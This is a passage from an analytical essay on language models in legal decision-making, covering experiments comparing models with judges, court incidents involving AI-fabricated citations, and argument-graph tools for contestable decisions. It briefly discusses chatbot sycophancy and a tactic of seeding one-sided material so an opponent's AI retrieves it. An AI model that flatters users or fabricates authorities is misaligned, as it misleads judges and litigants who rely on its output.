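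A follow-up by Posner and Saran (2026), *Silicon Formalism*, uses an ordinary car accident. A court sets damages of $750,000 for a passenger's injuries, and the judge must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska did not. A judge in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a judge in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. The designers of the original experiment took this to be the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident, which was never the state where it happened.

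By this measure, 61 federal judges followed the law 52% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each followed it in all 200 runs. Older models followed it less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 92% of the time and GPT-4o 90%. GPT-4.1 did so only 50% of the time because it applied the law of the parties' home state even in Wyoming.

Most of the gap between 100% and the judges' 52% comes from South Dakota. According to the published counts, the judges followed Wyoming's clear rule in 10 of 13 cases and South Dakota's looser standard in 22 of 48. Posner and Saran doubt that the looser standard has only one right answer. It requires courts to consider several connections, including the place of the injury, and allows them to depart from the law of the parties' home state. Some of the decisions counted as errors may therefore have been legitimate judgments.

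Others were plain mistakes. Of the 26 judges who gave the unexpected answer in South Dakota, 14 wrote that the parties lived in different states. This was true only because the defendant had moved after the accident, and the test depends on where the parties lived at the time. The judges had just 50 minutes and no clerks, but GPT-5 never made this mistake.

Some judges may also have avoided the cap because they thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman two thirds of her damages. Only 31% of the judges applied it, although the designers thought the law required 46% to do so, and two judges in Wyoming openly relied on public policy to avoid it. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019.

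In the war crimes study, Posner and Saran argue that the model is not a better judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students, and few people would say that students judge better than professionals. This argument is weak, because students might follow precedent more reliably than judges and still be worse at everything else the job requires. The judges' departures from precedent in that study are also hard to defend, since a defendant should not lose his appeal for having mocked the court. Judges' reluctance to apply the damages cap is easier to defend. In the later study, Posner and Saran leave open whether the model is the better judge, which seems right, because the answer depends on why a judge departs from the rule.

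GPT-5's consistency also has a disadvantage for an assistant. It chose the law of the parties' home state in all 100 South Dakota runs, although Posner and Saran consider the question arguable. A judge who saw only this recommendation would have no reason to suspect that there was an opposing argument.

### Supplying the court's doctrine

Human judges have to justify their decisions under established legal doctrine, which limits what they can decide. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether doctrine can also guide a language model. They gave seven models the facts of 13 Strasbourg cases on freedom of assembly, varied what else the models received, and asked for an outcome with reasons.

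One version gave the model an outline of the court's four stages of analysis, such as whether the state had interfered with the right and whether it had a justification. In other versions, a program searched the court's guide to its case law for relevant passages, or selected parts of a map that linked each stage to its legal tests, questions and precedents. Two further versions used both the passages and the map. One gave them to the model side by side, and in the other, GPT-5 first combined them into a plan that listed the decisive questions and precedents without answering the questions.

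| Material besides the facts | Outcome matches the court's | Change in percentage points | Quality of answer (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | – | 0.64 |
| Outline of the doctrine | 75% | +2 (not significant) | 0.64 |
| Passages from the guide | 80% | +7 | 0.68 |
| Map of the doctrine | 87% | +14 | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90% | +17 | 0.71 |
| Passages and map, combined by GPT-5 | 96% | +23 | 0.78 |

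Telling a model how the court structures its analysis made almost no difference, presumably because the models already knew its four stages but lacked the details. With access to the details, the models reached outcomes and gave reasons closer to the court's, and organising the details first helped most.

The gains are probably real, but they are less certain than they appear in the table, because all 4,914 observations come from the same 13 cases. The results for individual models were also erratic. With passages from the guide, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77% to 100%, while GPT-5's with high reasoning fell from 85% to 54%.

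Another problem is that a model may recall a case's outcome from its training data. Engel and colleagues included two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training ended before the court decided any of the 13 cases. But the plan in the last row came from GPT-5, whose more recent training data may include some of the outcomes. The guide, from 2025, could also mention some of the cases, unless the researchers removed them.

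The quality scores come mainly from other language models, which compared each answer with the court's judgment. About a quarter of the marks were for the use of precedents and sources, which a model can hardly cite well without having them. Engel and colleagues also report a composite score with much larger gains, from 0.48 without extra material to 0.70 with GPT-5's plan. Part of this score measures how well an answer uses the retrieved material. The stated method omits this part when nothing was retrieved, but the published figures are consistent with counting it as zero, so much of the apparent gain may come from how the score was calculated.

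The composite score was also a poor guide to whether the outcome was right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one scored higher only about 60% of the time. An expert who trusts a recommendation because its reasons read well would often trust a wrong one.

An argument assistant should give its model the relevant authorities, organised by legal question, rather than just telling it to reason like a court. This applies whether or not the model also decides which side should win.

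### Whether to delegate the choice

The newest model in these experiments is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and considerably stronger models have come out since. Posner and Saran's results suggest that these newer models will follow clear rules even more reliably. The newer models may also be harder to sway with a one-sided argument, as larger models usually were in Suttle and Lillis's tests. GPT-4o's mistakes are therefore a poor basis for judging the case for delegation.

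The best argument for letting a model choose is that people can measure its faults and correct for many of them. A court could run each case several times, swap the order of the arguments, replace the parties' briefs with arguments of equal quality, and send every case with an unstable outcome to a human judge. Nobody can do this with a judge, who reads the file once and may misremember the facts. Litigants would also get faster and more uniform decisions. Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes that require only the mechanical application of rules, with human judges reviewing the results. This could help people with small claims who face long waits.

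However, this argument is most convincing where there is little to weigh. In a hard case, the law allows either outcome, so no test can establish that the model's answer is correct. Running the model ten times would show only whether its answers are consistent. Someone still has to decide whether the applicant's family life matters more than the agency's efficiency, and the losing side is entitled to ask who decided this and why. Suttle and Lillis argue that societies appoint judges to make such decisions because they expect the judges to judge well, and that the decisions are meant to be the judges' own. The parties' arguments should inform a decision but not determine it. A judge can defend her decision, be reversed on appeal and, in some countries, lose an election over it. Posner and Saran add that people are unlikely to accept a machine as their judge unless they have influence over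 it comparable to their influence over judicial appointments.

This objection becomes stronger as more courts use the same model. Human judges disagree, as in the 15 split decisions, and higher courts and legislatures can learn from dissents where the law is unsettled. If every court used the same model, its usual answer to an open question would become the law everywhere without anyone having adopted it. Parties would also learn what influences the model's output and tailor their submissions to it.

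An official who signs a decision without weighing the arguments has not made the choice herself, although a defender of delegation could correctly reply that she remains formally accountable for it. Experiments on people, rather than on models, are needed to find out how often this happens.

The objection seems decisive for hard cases, and better models will not remove it because it does not depend on models making mistakes. Where the rules are clear, it is reasonable to delegate decisions to a model and have a human review them, though conventional software can often do the same work and is easier to check. In cases between these, a model's verdict may be useful to an official who has already reached her own. If the two verdicts differ, she can look for the argument responsible, provided the assistant shows her the arguments as well as the verdict.

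## What has gone wrong when model output was not checked

Many judges already use language models, but most of those who do use them infrequently. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 502 randomly chosen US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. About 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Five judges used AI to inform decisions, and two used it to make them. The judges preferred the AI features of established research platforms. For instance, 38% had used Westlaw's, compared with 29% who had used ChatGPT.

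With so few replies, chance could shift the 62% by about nine points either way, and judges with strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer. The judges also seem to disagree about what counts as using AI. Fifteen judges, including three weekly users, reported using one of the tools but also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". One judge used no AI tools but was given findings by a spouse who did.

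Some judges did not know whether their staff used AI, and about a quarter had no official policy on it. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write another on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases cited in the AI's memo did not exist. The clerk was well placed to notice because she had just researched the question herself.

### Five precedents that did not exist

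In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales examined two cases in which lawyers had put false authorities before a judge. In the first, Haringey council decided that a Mr Ayinde had no priority need for housing. He asked for a review, then sued because the council had not housed him in the meantime.

His barrister, who was still in training, wrote the legal grounds for his claim and cited five judgments that do not exist. In one, *El Gendi v Camden*, the High Court had supposedly held that failing to provide accommodation during a review was a breach of duty. The reference number she gave belongs to a real judgment about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide this accommodation, but under the Act a council "may" do so.

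Haringey Law Centre, an overstretched charity, acted for Ayinde and relied on the barrister. Its staff did not normally check barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to them that she would cite cases that did not exist. The council's solicitor could not find the cases and wrote to the law centre, whose staff repeatedly asked the barrister for copies. She eventually sent them a draft reply that called the mistakes "cosmetic errors" and promised to correct them later. The supervising solicitor approved it after changing "me" and "I" to "we".

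A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI, but later suggested that she might have relied on AI summaries in internet search results without realising it. The High Court saw two possible explanations: she had included the fake cases deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. She also argued that her legal principles were sound and only the citations were wrong. But she had also misstated the Act by claiming that the council had to house Ayinde.

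In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million. He did his own legal research, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking it. A court assistant later checked all 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one that bore the name of the judge who was reading the application. Many of the other cases lacked the quoted passages or were irrelevant.

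In both cases, the solicitors put someone else's citations before the court without looking up the judgments.

### Two withdrawn federal rulings

Judges have also issued rulings with such errors. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey published an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about mistakes in it. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed them in a letter to the judge. The opinion contained quotations that do not appear in the cited decisions, got the outcomes of some cases backwards, and attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in the cited sources. The last mistake is especially serious in a securities case, which may depend on exactly what a company told its investors.

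Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Neals's rules prohibited this use, but he had only communicated them orally. The court then released an early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews and citation checks.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency measure, in a case brought by a teachers' federation. According to Grassley's letter to Wingate (2025), the order referred to people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute, and cited declarations by four individuals who appear nowhere in the case. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public court documents. His staff, too, had posted an early draft without the usual review.

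Neals blamed "human error" and Wingate "a lapse in human oversight". Both explanations are fair, but neither judge said whether he had read the draft before it went out in his name. If he had not, the problem was bigger than some false statements, because he had not adopted the draft's reasons as his own.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach printouts of all cited cases. The printouts would expose an invented precedent, but the errors listed in Grassley's letter concerned the parties, the statute and the evidence. The second clerk could catch those errors only by comparing the draft with the case file.

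### The Quebec judgment and the Quebec award

In March 2026, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment appeared to cite cases that do not exist. The judgment awarded more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. According to *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian legal magazine *National*, the defendants have appealed and allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that AI was involved.

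A court has already ruled on another Quebec case, so more is known about it. The health agency Santé Québec had refused a payment and argued that the other side had disputed the refusal too late. An arbitrator agreed and dismissed the claim in August 2025. The law firm Gowling WLG reports in *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* that his reasons cited three court cases, an arbitral award and an academic article, none of which exist. He also cited a real labour tribunal decision that did not support his point.

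The Québec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award that cited invented cases. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, report that the court considered the cases likely to be AI-generated and central to the reasoning, and concluded that the arbitrator had effectively delegated the writing of his reasons. The court did not prohibit arbitrators from using AI. Blakes' *When AI Hallucinates the Law* notes that an award with erroneous references will not always be overturned, and the blog Administrative Law Matters explains that a decision might survive if the errors are peripheral.

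Laying out a decision as a network of arguments makes it easier to judge whether an error is central or peripheral. A reviewer can remove every argument that depends on a fabricated source and see which conclusions are still supported. In the Quebec award, little would have remained, because the arbitrator had relied on no other cases or articles.

### What the counts measure

Damien Charlotin maintains an international database of such incidents. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

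These trackers include an error only if somebody notices it and makes it public. According to an article in National, a separate count, which stood at 249, covers only what judges and other adjudicators "catch and write about". Some suspected cases may not involve AI. Above all, the counts leave out error-free documents written with AI, so they cannot show how often AI-assisted drafting goes wrong. The numbers may rise because people use the tools more, courts check more, or users have become careless.

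The counts also over-represent disputes in which someone had a reason to check. The council's solicitor found the false citations in *Ayinde*, and the opposing lawyers reported the errors in both American rulings. An applicant for a small benefit often has no lawyer and may not know how to look up a judgment. If an official rejected the application based on an invented precedent, the mistake might never reach a court or be recorded in a database.

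### Which errors a link would expose

Invented sources attract the most attention but are the easiest errors to catch. The other errors are citing real sources that do not support the claim, omitting counterarguments, and misreading the facts in plausible ways. An argument assistant that links every premise to its source would help with some of these errors much more than with others.

An assistant cannot link to a source that does not exist. A conventional program can check a citation by looking up the reference number, comparing the case name and searching the text for the quoted words. *El Gendi* would have failed the name check because its number leads to a case with a different name. The assistant has to take the document from an independent collection. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case that the High Court summarises, a judge ordered a lawyer to produce the cases ChatGPT had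 cited, and the lawyer went back to ChatGPT and asked it to summarise them.

Jaitley and colleagues point out that specialised legal research tools can use real cases to reduce fabricated citations, but that errors such as a wrong summary of a ruling are harder to eliminate. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that between 17% and 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that did not support them. Both companies have since released newer tools, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

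An expert who follows a link can sometimes spot this kind of error in seconds. Anyone who opened the Housing Act at the right subsection would have seen the word "may". At other times, someone has to read and understand the cited cases to find the error. In *Zzaman*, a British tax case, a man without a lawyer used AI to prepare arguments that cited genuine cases, none of which supported his points.

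Checking the sources of an argument does not reveal what the argument leaves out, but asking for the other side's case might. The tribunal in *Zzaman* suggested that litigants ask an AI tool about the weaknesses of their own case. The High Court doubted that this would materially reduce the risks, and called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard". The High Court is right about invented cases, since a model that makes up a precedent can also make up a criticism. But an assistant required to argue for Haringey would probably have found the missing counterargument, which is that the Act gives the council a choice.

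Sometimes a counterargument exists but the model cannot find it. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, warns that a party could exploit this by publishing its own view of a question on which little else is accessible, so that the other side's AI retrieves it. His example is a French dispute over which of two bodies can review a budget the government adopts by ordinance. Scholars have debated this largely in specialist journals. A judge's AI assistant might therefore display a single well-sourced argument with no reply, and she could easily conclude the question is settled. The assistant would be more accurate if it displayed "no reply found" and listed where it searched.

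Links to the case file work well against invented facts. Nobody could have linked the four declarations in Wingate's order to anything, because the people who supposedly made them appear nowhere in the case. A plausible misreading is harder to catch this way, because the link leads to a real document. In the case of the sick child, the official may need to read beyond the highlighted line of the hospital letter, since another page might show that the child went back into hospital a day later.

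None of the incidents described above clearly involved such a subtle misreading. These mistakes may be rare, but more likely they are seldom discovered, or courts treat them as ordinary errors when they are.

### Good organisation can hide a mistake

If software wrongly displays only the word "inadmissible", a careful official will want to know why. She may not ask if it also displays four premises, a precedent and a reply to the applicant, because these seem to answer her question. The true parts of the argument also make the false part more believable. If one of ten linked claims is wrong, an official who checks three at random will miss the error 70% of the time, and after finding three correct claims she will probably trust the rest more.

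People also tend to correct the errors they know about and leave the others. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, the court questioned two citations in a brief based partly on AI-generated research. The lawyers removed those two and refiled the brief with about six AI errors still in it.

Readers could once spot some fabrications by their awkward writing. The judge in *Mata* called the legal analysis in one invented opinion "gibberish". In *Ayinde*, the High Court noticed American spelling and a formulaic style. Current models write much better than those of 2023, so readers can rely less on such signs.

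According to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), Judge Braswell, who receives many documents from people without lawyers, can usually understand their arguments better when they have used AI. She gets through these filings faster and thinks she can help the litigants more as a result. But she also finds invented material and other errors in some of them, and says she has to be "really careful". A judge who has to work out what a confused filing means may notice that something is missing, but she can read a clear filing without that extra scrutiny.

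Even so, an argument with sources is better than a bare answer for an expert who is willing to check. To test a bare answer of "inadmissible", the official would have to research the whole case herself. An argument shows her where to look, and finding one false premise may be enough to reject the argument. But she may assume from the links that somebody has already followed them, as the law centre did with the barrister's citations.

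### People make mistakes too

Human drafting also produces errors, and some are just as bad. Long before ChatGPT, an English barrister went to prison for 12 months for deliberately causing someone else to put a fake authority before a court. Honest mistakes are far more common. More than half of the Dutch social assistance decisions in the studies that Prakken cites had a legal defect. In Posner and Saran's car accident experiment, 14 judges working without a language model plausibly misread the facts and mixed up where the parties lived.

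It would therefore be unfair to compare AI-assisted drafting with perfect drafting. But these examples do not show whether AI-assisted drafting is more accurate than unassisted drafting. A better test would give the same case files to people with and without an assistant and count all four kinds of error in what they write.

It is also hard to tell afterwards whether an error came from a person or a model. *Judge slams Ontario lawyer for filing made-up legal quotes* (Humphreys, 2026) describes a lawyer who filed seven fake quotations and blamed human error. The judge was sceptical and wrote that the case might involve "the next generation of AI hallucinations".

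Lawyers' checking habits developed around human mistakes. A tired lawyer may misread a precedent or cite the wrong page, but honest lawyers rarely invent judgments, so a solicitor could reasonably take a barrister's word that a case existed. Language models can make errors that these habits do not catch, so they may do more harm than people who make just as many mistakes, at least until the habits change.

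Writing without a model also provided a check, because a lawyer normally had to open a judgment before describing it. In *What We Lose When Lawyers Let LLMs Write*, Mukherjee and Chakrabarty (2026) ask what is lost when lawyers hand over their writing to language models. This check is one likely loss, since a lawyer can now file a polished paragraph about a case she has never seen.

These failures are no reason for lawyers or judges to be embarrassed about using AI. Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, objects to "AI-shaming" in the title of his December post on the rise of AI-written judicial opinions, *Against AI-Shaming v2* (2026). A practical reason to agree with him is that people who fear embarrassment will hide their use of AI. Neals's intern told nobody about using ChatGPT, so nobody had a special reason to look for invented quotations. Courts can punish people for failing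 to check AI output without condemning the tool. The High Court took this approach in *Ayinde*, where it called AI potentially useful in litigation and criticised the lawyers for what they had failed to verify.

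## How the expert inspects, changes and overrules the argument

Contestability means that a person can challenge part of the reasoning and see the result change accordingly. If the assistant can only display arguments, an official who opens the hospital letter and sees that it contradicts the applicant has to work out for herself which conclusions depended on the faulty argument.

In Vasileiou and colleagues' design, a language model would propose the arguments and a separate program would calculate which conclusions they support. When the user adds an argument or changes a weight, the program would recalculate everything that depends on it. In their example, the system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition effectively. If the physician adds that this patient has a contraindication, the system may instead advise against the drug.

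A chatbot may also change its answer when told it is wrong, but perhaps only because of the sycophancy that Suttle and Lillis describe. In a formal recalculation, stated rules limit how the result can change.

### Arguments with strengths

In Dung's procedure for the grounded set, an argument is accepted, rejected or left undecided, but many objections should only weaken an argument. For example, the objection that the parent of a sick child can still fill in a form weakens his excuse but does not necessarily defeat it.

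A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework can represent such partial effects. It is "bipolar" because it contains support as well as attack, and it has four parts:

- a finite set of arguments, Args
- an attack relation, Att ⊆ Args × Args
- a support relation, Supp ⊆ Args × Args, which shares no pair with Att
- a function τ that gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1

The base score is an argument's weight before its attackers and supporters count, and its strength is its weight afterwards. A common way to calculate strengths is DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). It first combines the strengths of an argument's attackers, v₁ to vₙ, into a single number a:

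a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

The same formula combines the supporters into a number s. If an argument has no attackers, a is 0, and if it has no supporters, s is 0. An argument with base score v₀ then has the strength

v₀ − v₀(a − s) if a ≥ s
v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if s > a

Attackers lower an argument's strength towards 0 and supporters raise it towards 1. The size of the change depends on how much one side outweighs the other. The calculation starts with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters, whose strength equals their base score, and works up to the main claim.

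Suppose the claim that the late applicant has a reasonable excuse starts at 0.5. The precedent about the sick applicant supports it with strength 0.8, and the objection about filling in a form attacks it with strength 0.6. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6. The official reads the hospital letter and adds a second objection, with strength 0.7, that the child went home two weeks before the deadline. The two objections have a combined strength of 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88, and the claim falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.88 − 0.8) = 0.46.

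The table shows how much depends on the way she enters the letter.

| What the official does | Attackers (a) | Supporters (s) | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the letter out | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Adds it at 0.7, against the claim | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Adds it at 0.4, against the claim | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Adds it at 0.7, against the argument from precedent | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

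The last version is probably the best, because the argument from precedent assumes that illness caused this delay too, and the letter casts doubt on that assumption. But an official without training in formal argumentation could easily attach the letter to the claim instead, which would give a much closer result.

### ArgLLM-App

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a web application that lets people edit such a graph. The user enters a claim that is either true or false, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". A language model writes arguments for and against the claim and gives each one a base score, labelled "confidence" in the application. DF-QuAD, or another method the user selects, then calculates the claim's strength.

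Each argument has a slider for its base score and buttons for adding an attacker or a supporter. The user can also upload a PDF for the model to draw on, or type new information into a chat window, and the application turns this into attackers and supporters. The model determines where the information from the chat goes, so an official who typed in the date of the child's discharge would still have to check which argument it attacked.

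The graph has at most two layers below the claim, because Dejl and colleagues want to avoid overloading the user. With one attacker and one supporter for each argument, a full graph has seven arguments in total, which is manageable. But the settings allow up to four of each, which would raise the total to 73.

### Corrections that apply to later cases

An edit in ArgLLM-App affects only the claim on the screen. If the model overrates the same argument in the next case, the official has to correct it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) calls this local contestability. It introduces another system, ArgEval, in which corrections carry over to later cases, and calls that global contestability.

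ArgEval starts from policy documents instead of a single case. A language model reads the documents, lists the possible decisions and builds a general argument graph for each. Every argument has a condition that states when it applies. For a new case, the model extracts the relevant facts, and a program removes the arguments whose conditions the case does not meet. DF-QuAD then scores the remaining arguments. If a user changes an argument in the general graph, the change affects every later case that meets that argument's condition.

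The researchers tested ArgEval on medicine, not law. It recommended treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. The test covered 360 invented patients and nine treatments, and an oncologist helped write the rules that determined the correct answers. For one patient, a version of ArgEval had ranked surgery and a higher dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The researchers adjusted the scores of the arguments about the radiotherapy. They also reworded the descriptions of two facts so that the model would treat surgery as unsuitable when the tumour is in the thalamus. These corrections to one case raised the share of acceptable scores across all the patients from 80% to 88%.

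This shows that the mechanism works, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew the correct answers when they made the corrections. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one correction could improve many cases. The scoring was also lenient. The acceptable ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" all meet at 0.5, so a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 might have got full marks. However, a separate measure of how well ArgEval ranked the treatments also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978. Nobody has yet studied how doctors use the system, or how judges would.

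In law, a correction that applies to all later cases is close to a general rule. Suppose the official thinks that the objection about filling in a form deserves 0.3 instead of 0.6. If she changes the general graph, later parents of sick children will benefit too. This treats like cases alike, but it also lets one official make policy for the whole agency, as the designers of the seven-day rule did. It would be safer to apply a correction only to the current case unless someone with the authority to set policy approves it for others. That person should first see which past cases the correction would have changed. Correcting a misread date or a badly described fact is less sensitive, and an agency could reasonably let officials make those corrections for all cases.

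### Where the scores come from

Both systems get their base scores by asking a language model for a number. According to Dejl and colleagues, an earlier comparison found that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. But it still depends on whether the model can weigh each argument. The official can check how 0.8 and 0.6 produce 0.6, but she can't check why the model chose 0.8 for the precedent and not 0.7. Dejl and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the result does follow from it, but the graph explains only how the scores are combined, not how the model chose them.

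At a minimum, it seems wise not to let the model score the main claim. The researchers ran ArgEval in eight pairs of versions that differed only in whether the claim's starting score came from the model or was set at 0.5. The versions that started at 0.5 did better in all eight pairs, in one case by 88% to 74%. When the model scores the claim, its initial judgment affects the result along with the arguments that are supposed to test that judgment.

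Even a starting strength of 0.5 is not neutral in law, because an applicant who has to prove his excuse loses when the arguments balance. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a strength of 0.6 for guilt should lead to an acquittal.

The scores also mix how probable a fact is with how strong a reason it gives. A score of 0.8 might mean that the child was very probably ill, or that a child's illness is a weighty reason to excuse a delay. Evidence can settle the first point, but the second is a value judgment. Two officials who agree on both points could still score the argument differently, because they have no definition of what 0.8 means.

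A judge who sees 0.46 may therefore mistake a guess for a measurement. In the example, raising the precedent's score from 0.8 to 0.89 would bring the claim's strength back above 0.5, and nobody could defend 0.89 over 0.8 in a written judgment. The calculation is more useful for testing whether the result holds when the scores change slightly. An assistant could vary each score by 0.1 up and down and show the judge which arguments would move the claim across 0.5. It could then leave out the claim's strength, which the judge doesn't need to see.

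### Who may change the argument

Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, present a system with no sliders. The user marks an argument as confirmed, questioned or rejected, and strict permissions govern what the language model may do. The system divides each argument into the six roles that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin distinguished. For the late application, they might look like this:

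| Role | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the argument is meant to establish | The applicant had a reasonable excuse. |
| Grounds | The evidence for the claim | His child was in hospital. |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the evidence relevant | A parent may put a sick child before a form. |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | A judge has accepted illness as an excuse. |
| Qualifier | A limit on the claim | Only if the hospital stay covered the deadline. |
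| Rebuttal | A reason why the claim may fail | The other parent could have applied. |

Dividing the argument this way helps people identify exactly what they dispute. The agency may accept that the child was in hospital and still dispute the warrant. Documents often leave the warrant unstated, so writing it down can expose the weakest step in the argument.

GroundWork keeps two graphs. A language model extracts the first from the documents, and nobody can change it during the analysis. The second is the user's working graph. Vink and colleagues define 13 core operations on it, 12 of them for the user. The user can bring in an extracted passage, write a new argument, link or delete arguments, or set evidence aside. The model's only operation is to record a result. Any new rebuttal it proposes stays outside the working graph until a user adds it. When the user changes something that a model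 summary relied on, the system marks the summary as out of date.

This rule suits legal work because someone has chosen to include every argument in the working graph. But it can't ensure that the expert thought about each choice, and a busy official could promote ten proposals without considering them. The model also influences her before she promotes anything, since it finds the evidence and labels each item as for or against a claim, although she can override the labels.

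Vink and colleagues illustrate the system with an invented Air Force lawyer defending against claims over the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. The Air Force had failed to report the gunman's criminal record to the FBI, and he later passed a background check and bought a rifle. The lawyer has to test the families' claim that this failure caused the deaths. In six documents, GroundWork finds mostly supporting evidence and only two items against the claim. She adds the awkward fact about the background check, and the system reports that it strengthens eight items and weakens none. She also adds the defence's reply that the gunman planned the attack himself, five years after his discharge. When she sets aside a report by the inspector general, half of the supporting evidence disappears.

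That last step helps her prepare for a hearing, because it shows her how much of the case would survive if she discredited the report. But it may mislead her if the trial court based its findings on the same report, because those findings stay in the graph even though the report they relied on is gone. She would have to link them to the report herself.

### What the attorney wanted

Vink and colleagues showed GroundWork to a data analyst, a business executive, a practising attorney and an immunologist, whom they found through their own professional networks. Each session lasted about an hour and consisted of an interview and a guided demonstration. The researchers did not measure whether anyone argued better with the system, so the study can suggest what is missing from such a tool but not whether it works.

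The attorney usually starts with a claim and then searches for material, whereas the analyst builds up a picture from fragments. The attorney said that lawyers normally keep the connections between claims and evidence in their heads. A graph could reduce what they have to remember. But the attorney warned that attorneys work in different ways and want freedom to try things out, which a rigid model might prevent. The analyst added that people come to understand the documents by organising them. A judge who receives a finished graph could miss that benefit.

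The attorney's most important point was that lawyers consider a case's authority as well as whether it supports a claim. They look at how recent the case is, which court decided it and how credible the source is. A supreme court decision outweighs any number of decisions from lower courts. GroundWork shows where each item came from but leaves these judgments to the user.

DF-QuAD handles the authority of higher courts badly unless someone builds it into the graph. Suppose a supreme court decision supports a claim at 0.8, and three lower-court decisions attack it at 0.5 each. The three attacks combine to 0.875, which is stronger than the support, so a claim that started at 0.5 falls to 0.46. This is wrong if the supreme court has settled the point. An expert could fix it by adding attacks from the supreme court decision on each of the other three, which raises the claim to 0.76. Vink and colleagues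 suggest that a model should collect facts such as the court and the date, while the expert decides how much they matter. Conventional software could probably add the level of the court from a database without a language model.

### Leaving out the recommendation

An expert can't forget a system's recommendation once she has seen it, even if she decides to ignore it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, therefore proposes leaving out the recommendation. He asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you mention. Of more than 100 people at a talk, all but three preferred Prudence, but this was easy to say because they didn't have to do the extra work of weighing the evidence.

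Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. The system may narrow the options, but the user chooses which hypothesis to examine and sees the evidence on both sides of it. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights three of seven possible diagnoses, and the doctor selects one. The tool then shows that the lesion's colour, position and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. An ordinary explanation would give only the reasons for the system's own answer.

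An argument assistant takes much the same approach to law as Miller's evaluative AI. Miller recommends this approach for decisions with serious consequences, when a person is accountable and has time to explore. It therefore suits a judge hearing an appeal better than an official with many overdue applications. He also concedes that evaluative AI does not help to determine how much an outcome matters to the people it affects, so the official would still have to choose between family life and administrative efficiency.

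Narrowing the options carries a risk in law. A doctor can choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, but lawyers invent new readings of a statute. If the software hides a reading because few courts have adopted it, the judge may never consider it. She should be able to open the full list of readings and add new ones.

### Is a ranking a recommendation?

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes building evaluative AI on quantitative argumentation. Hypotheses and evidence become weighted arguments, and the links between them can also have weights. A program calculates the strength of each hypothesis and ranks them. In a medical illustration, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie at 0.40, and a bronchodilator comes last at 0.31. Yin and colleagues list principles that a good ranking should obey, including that new evidence for a hypothesis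 should never lower its rank and that small changes in the weights should not reverse the order. Common methods satisfy the first of these principles, but Yin and colleagues don't know whether any of them satisfies the second.

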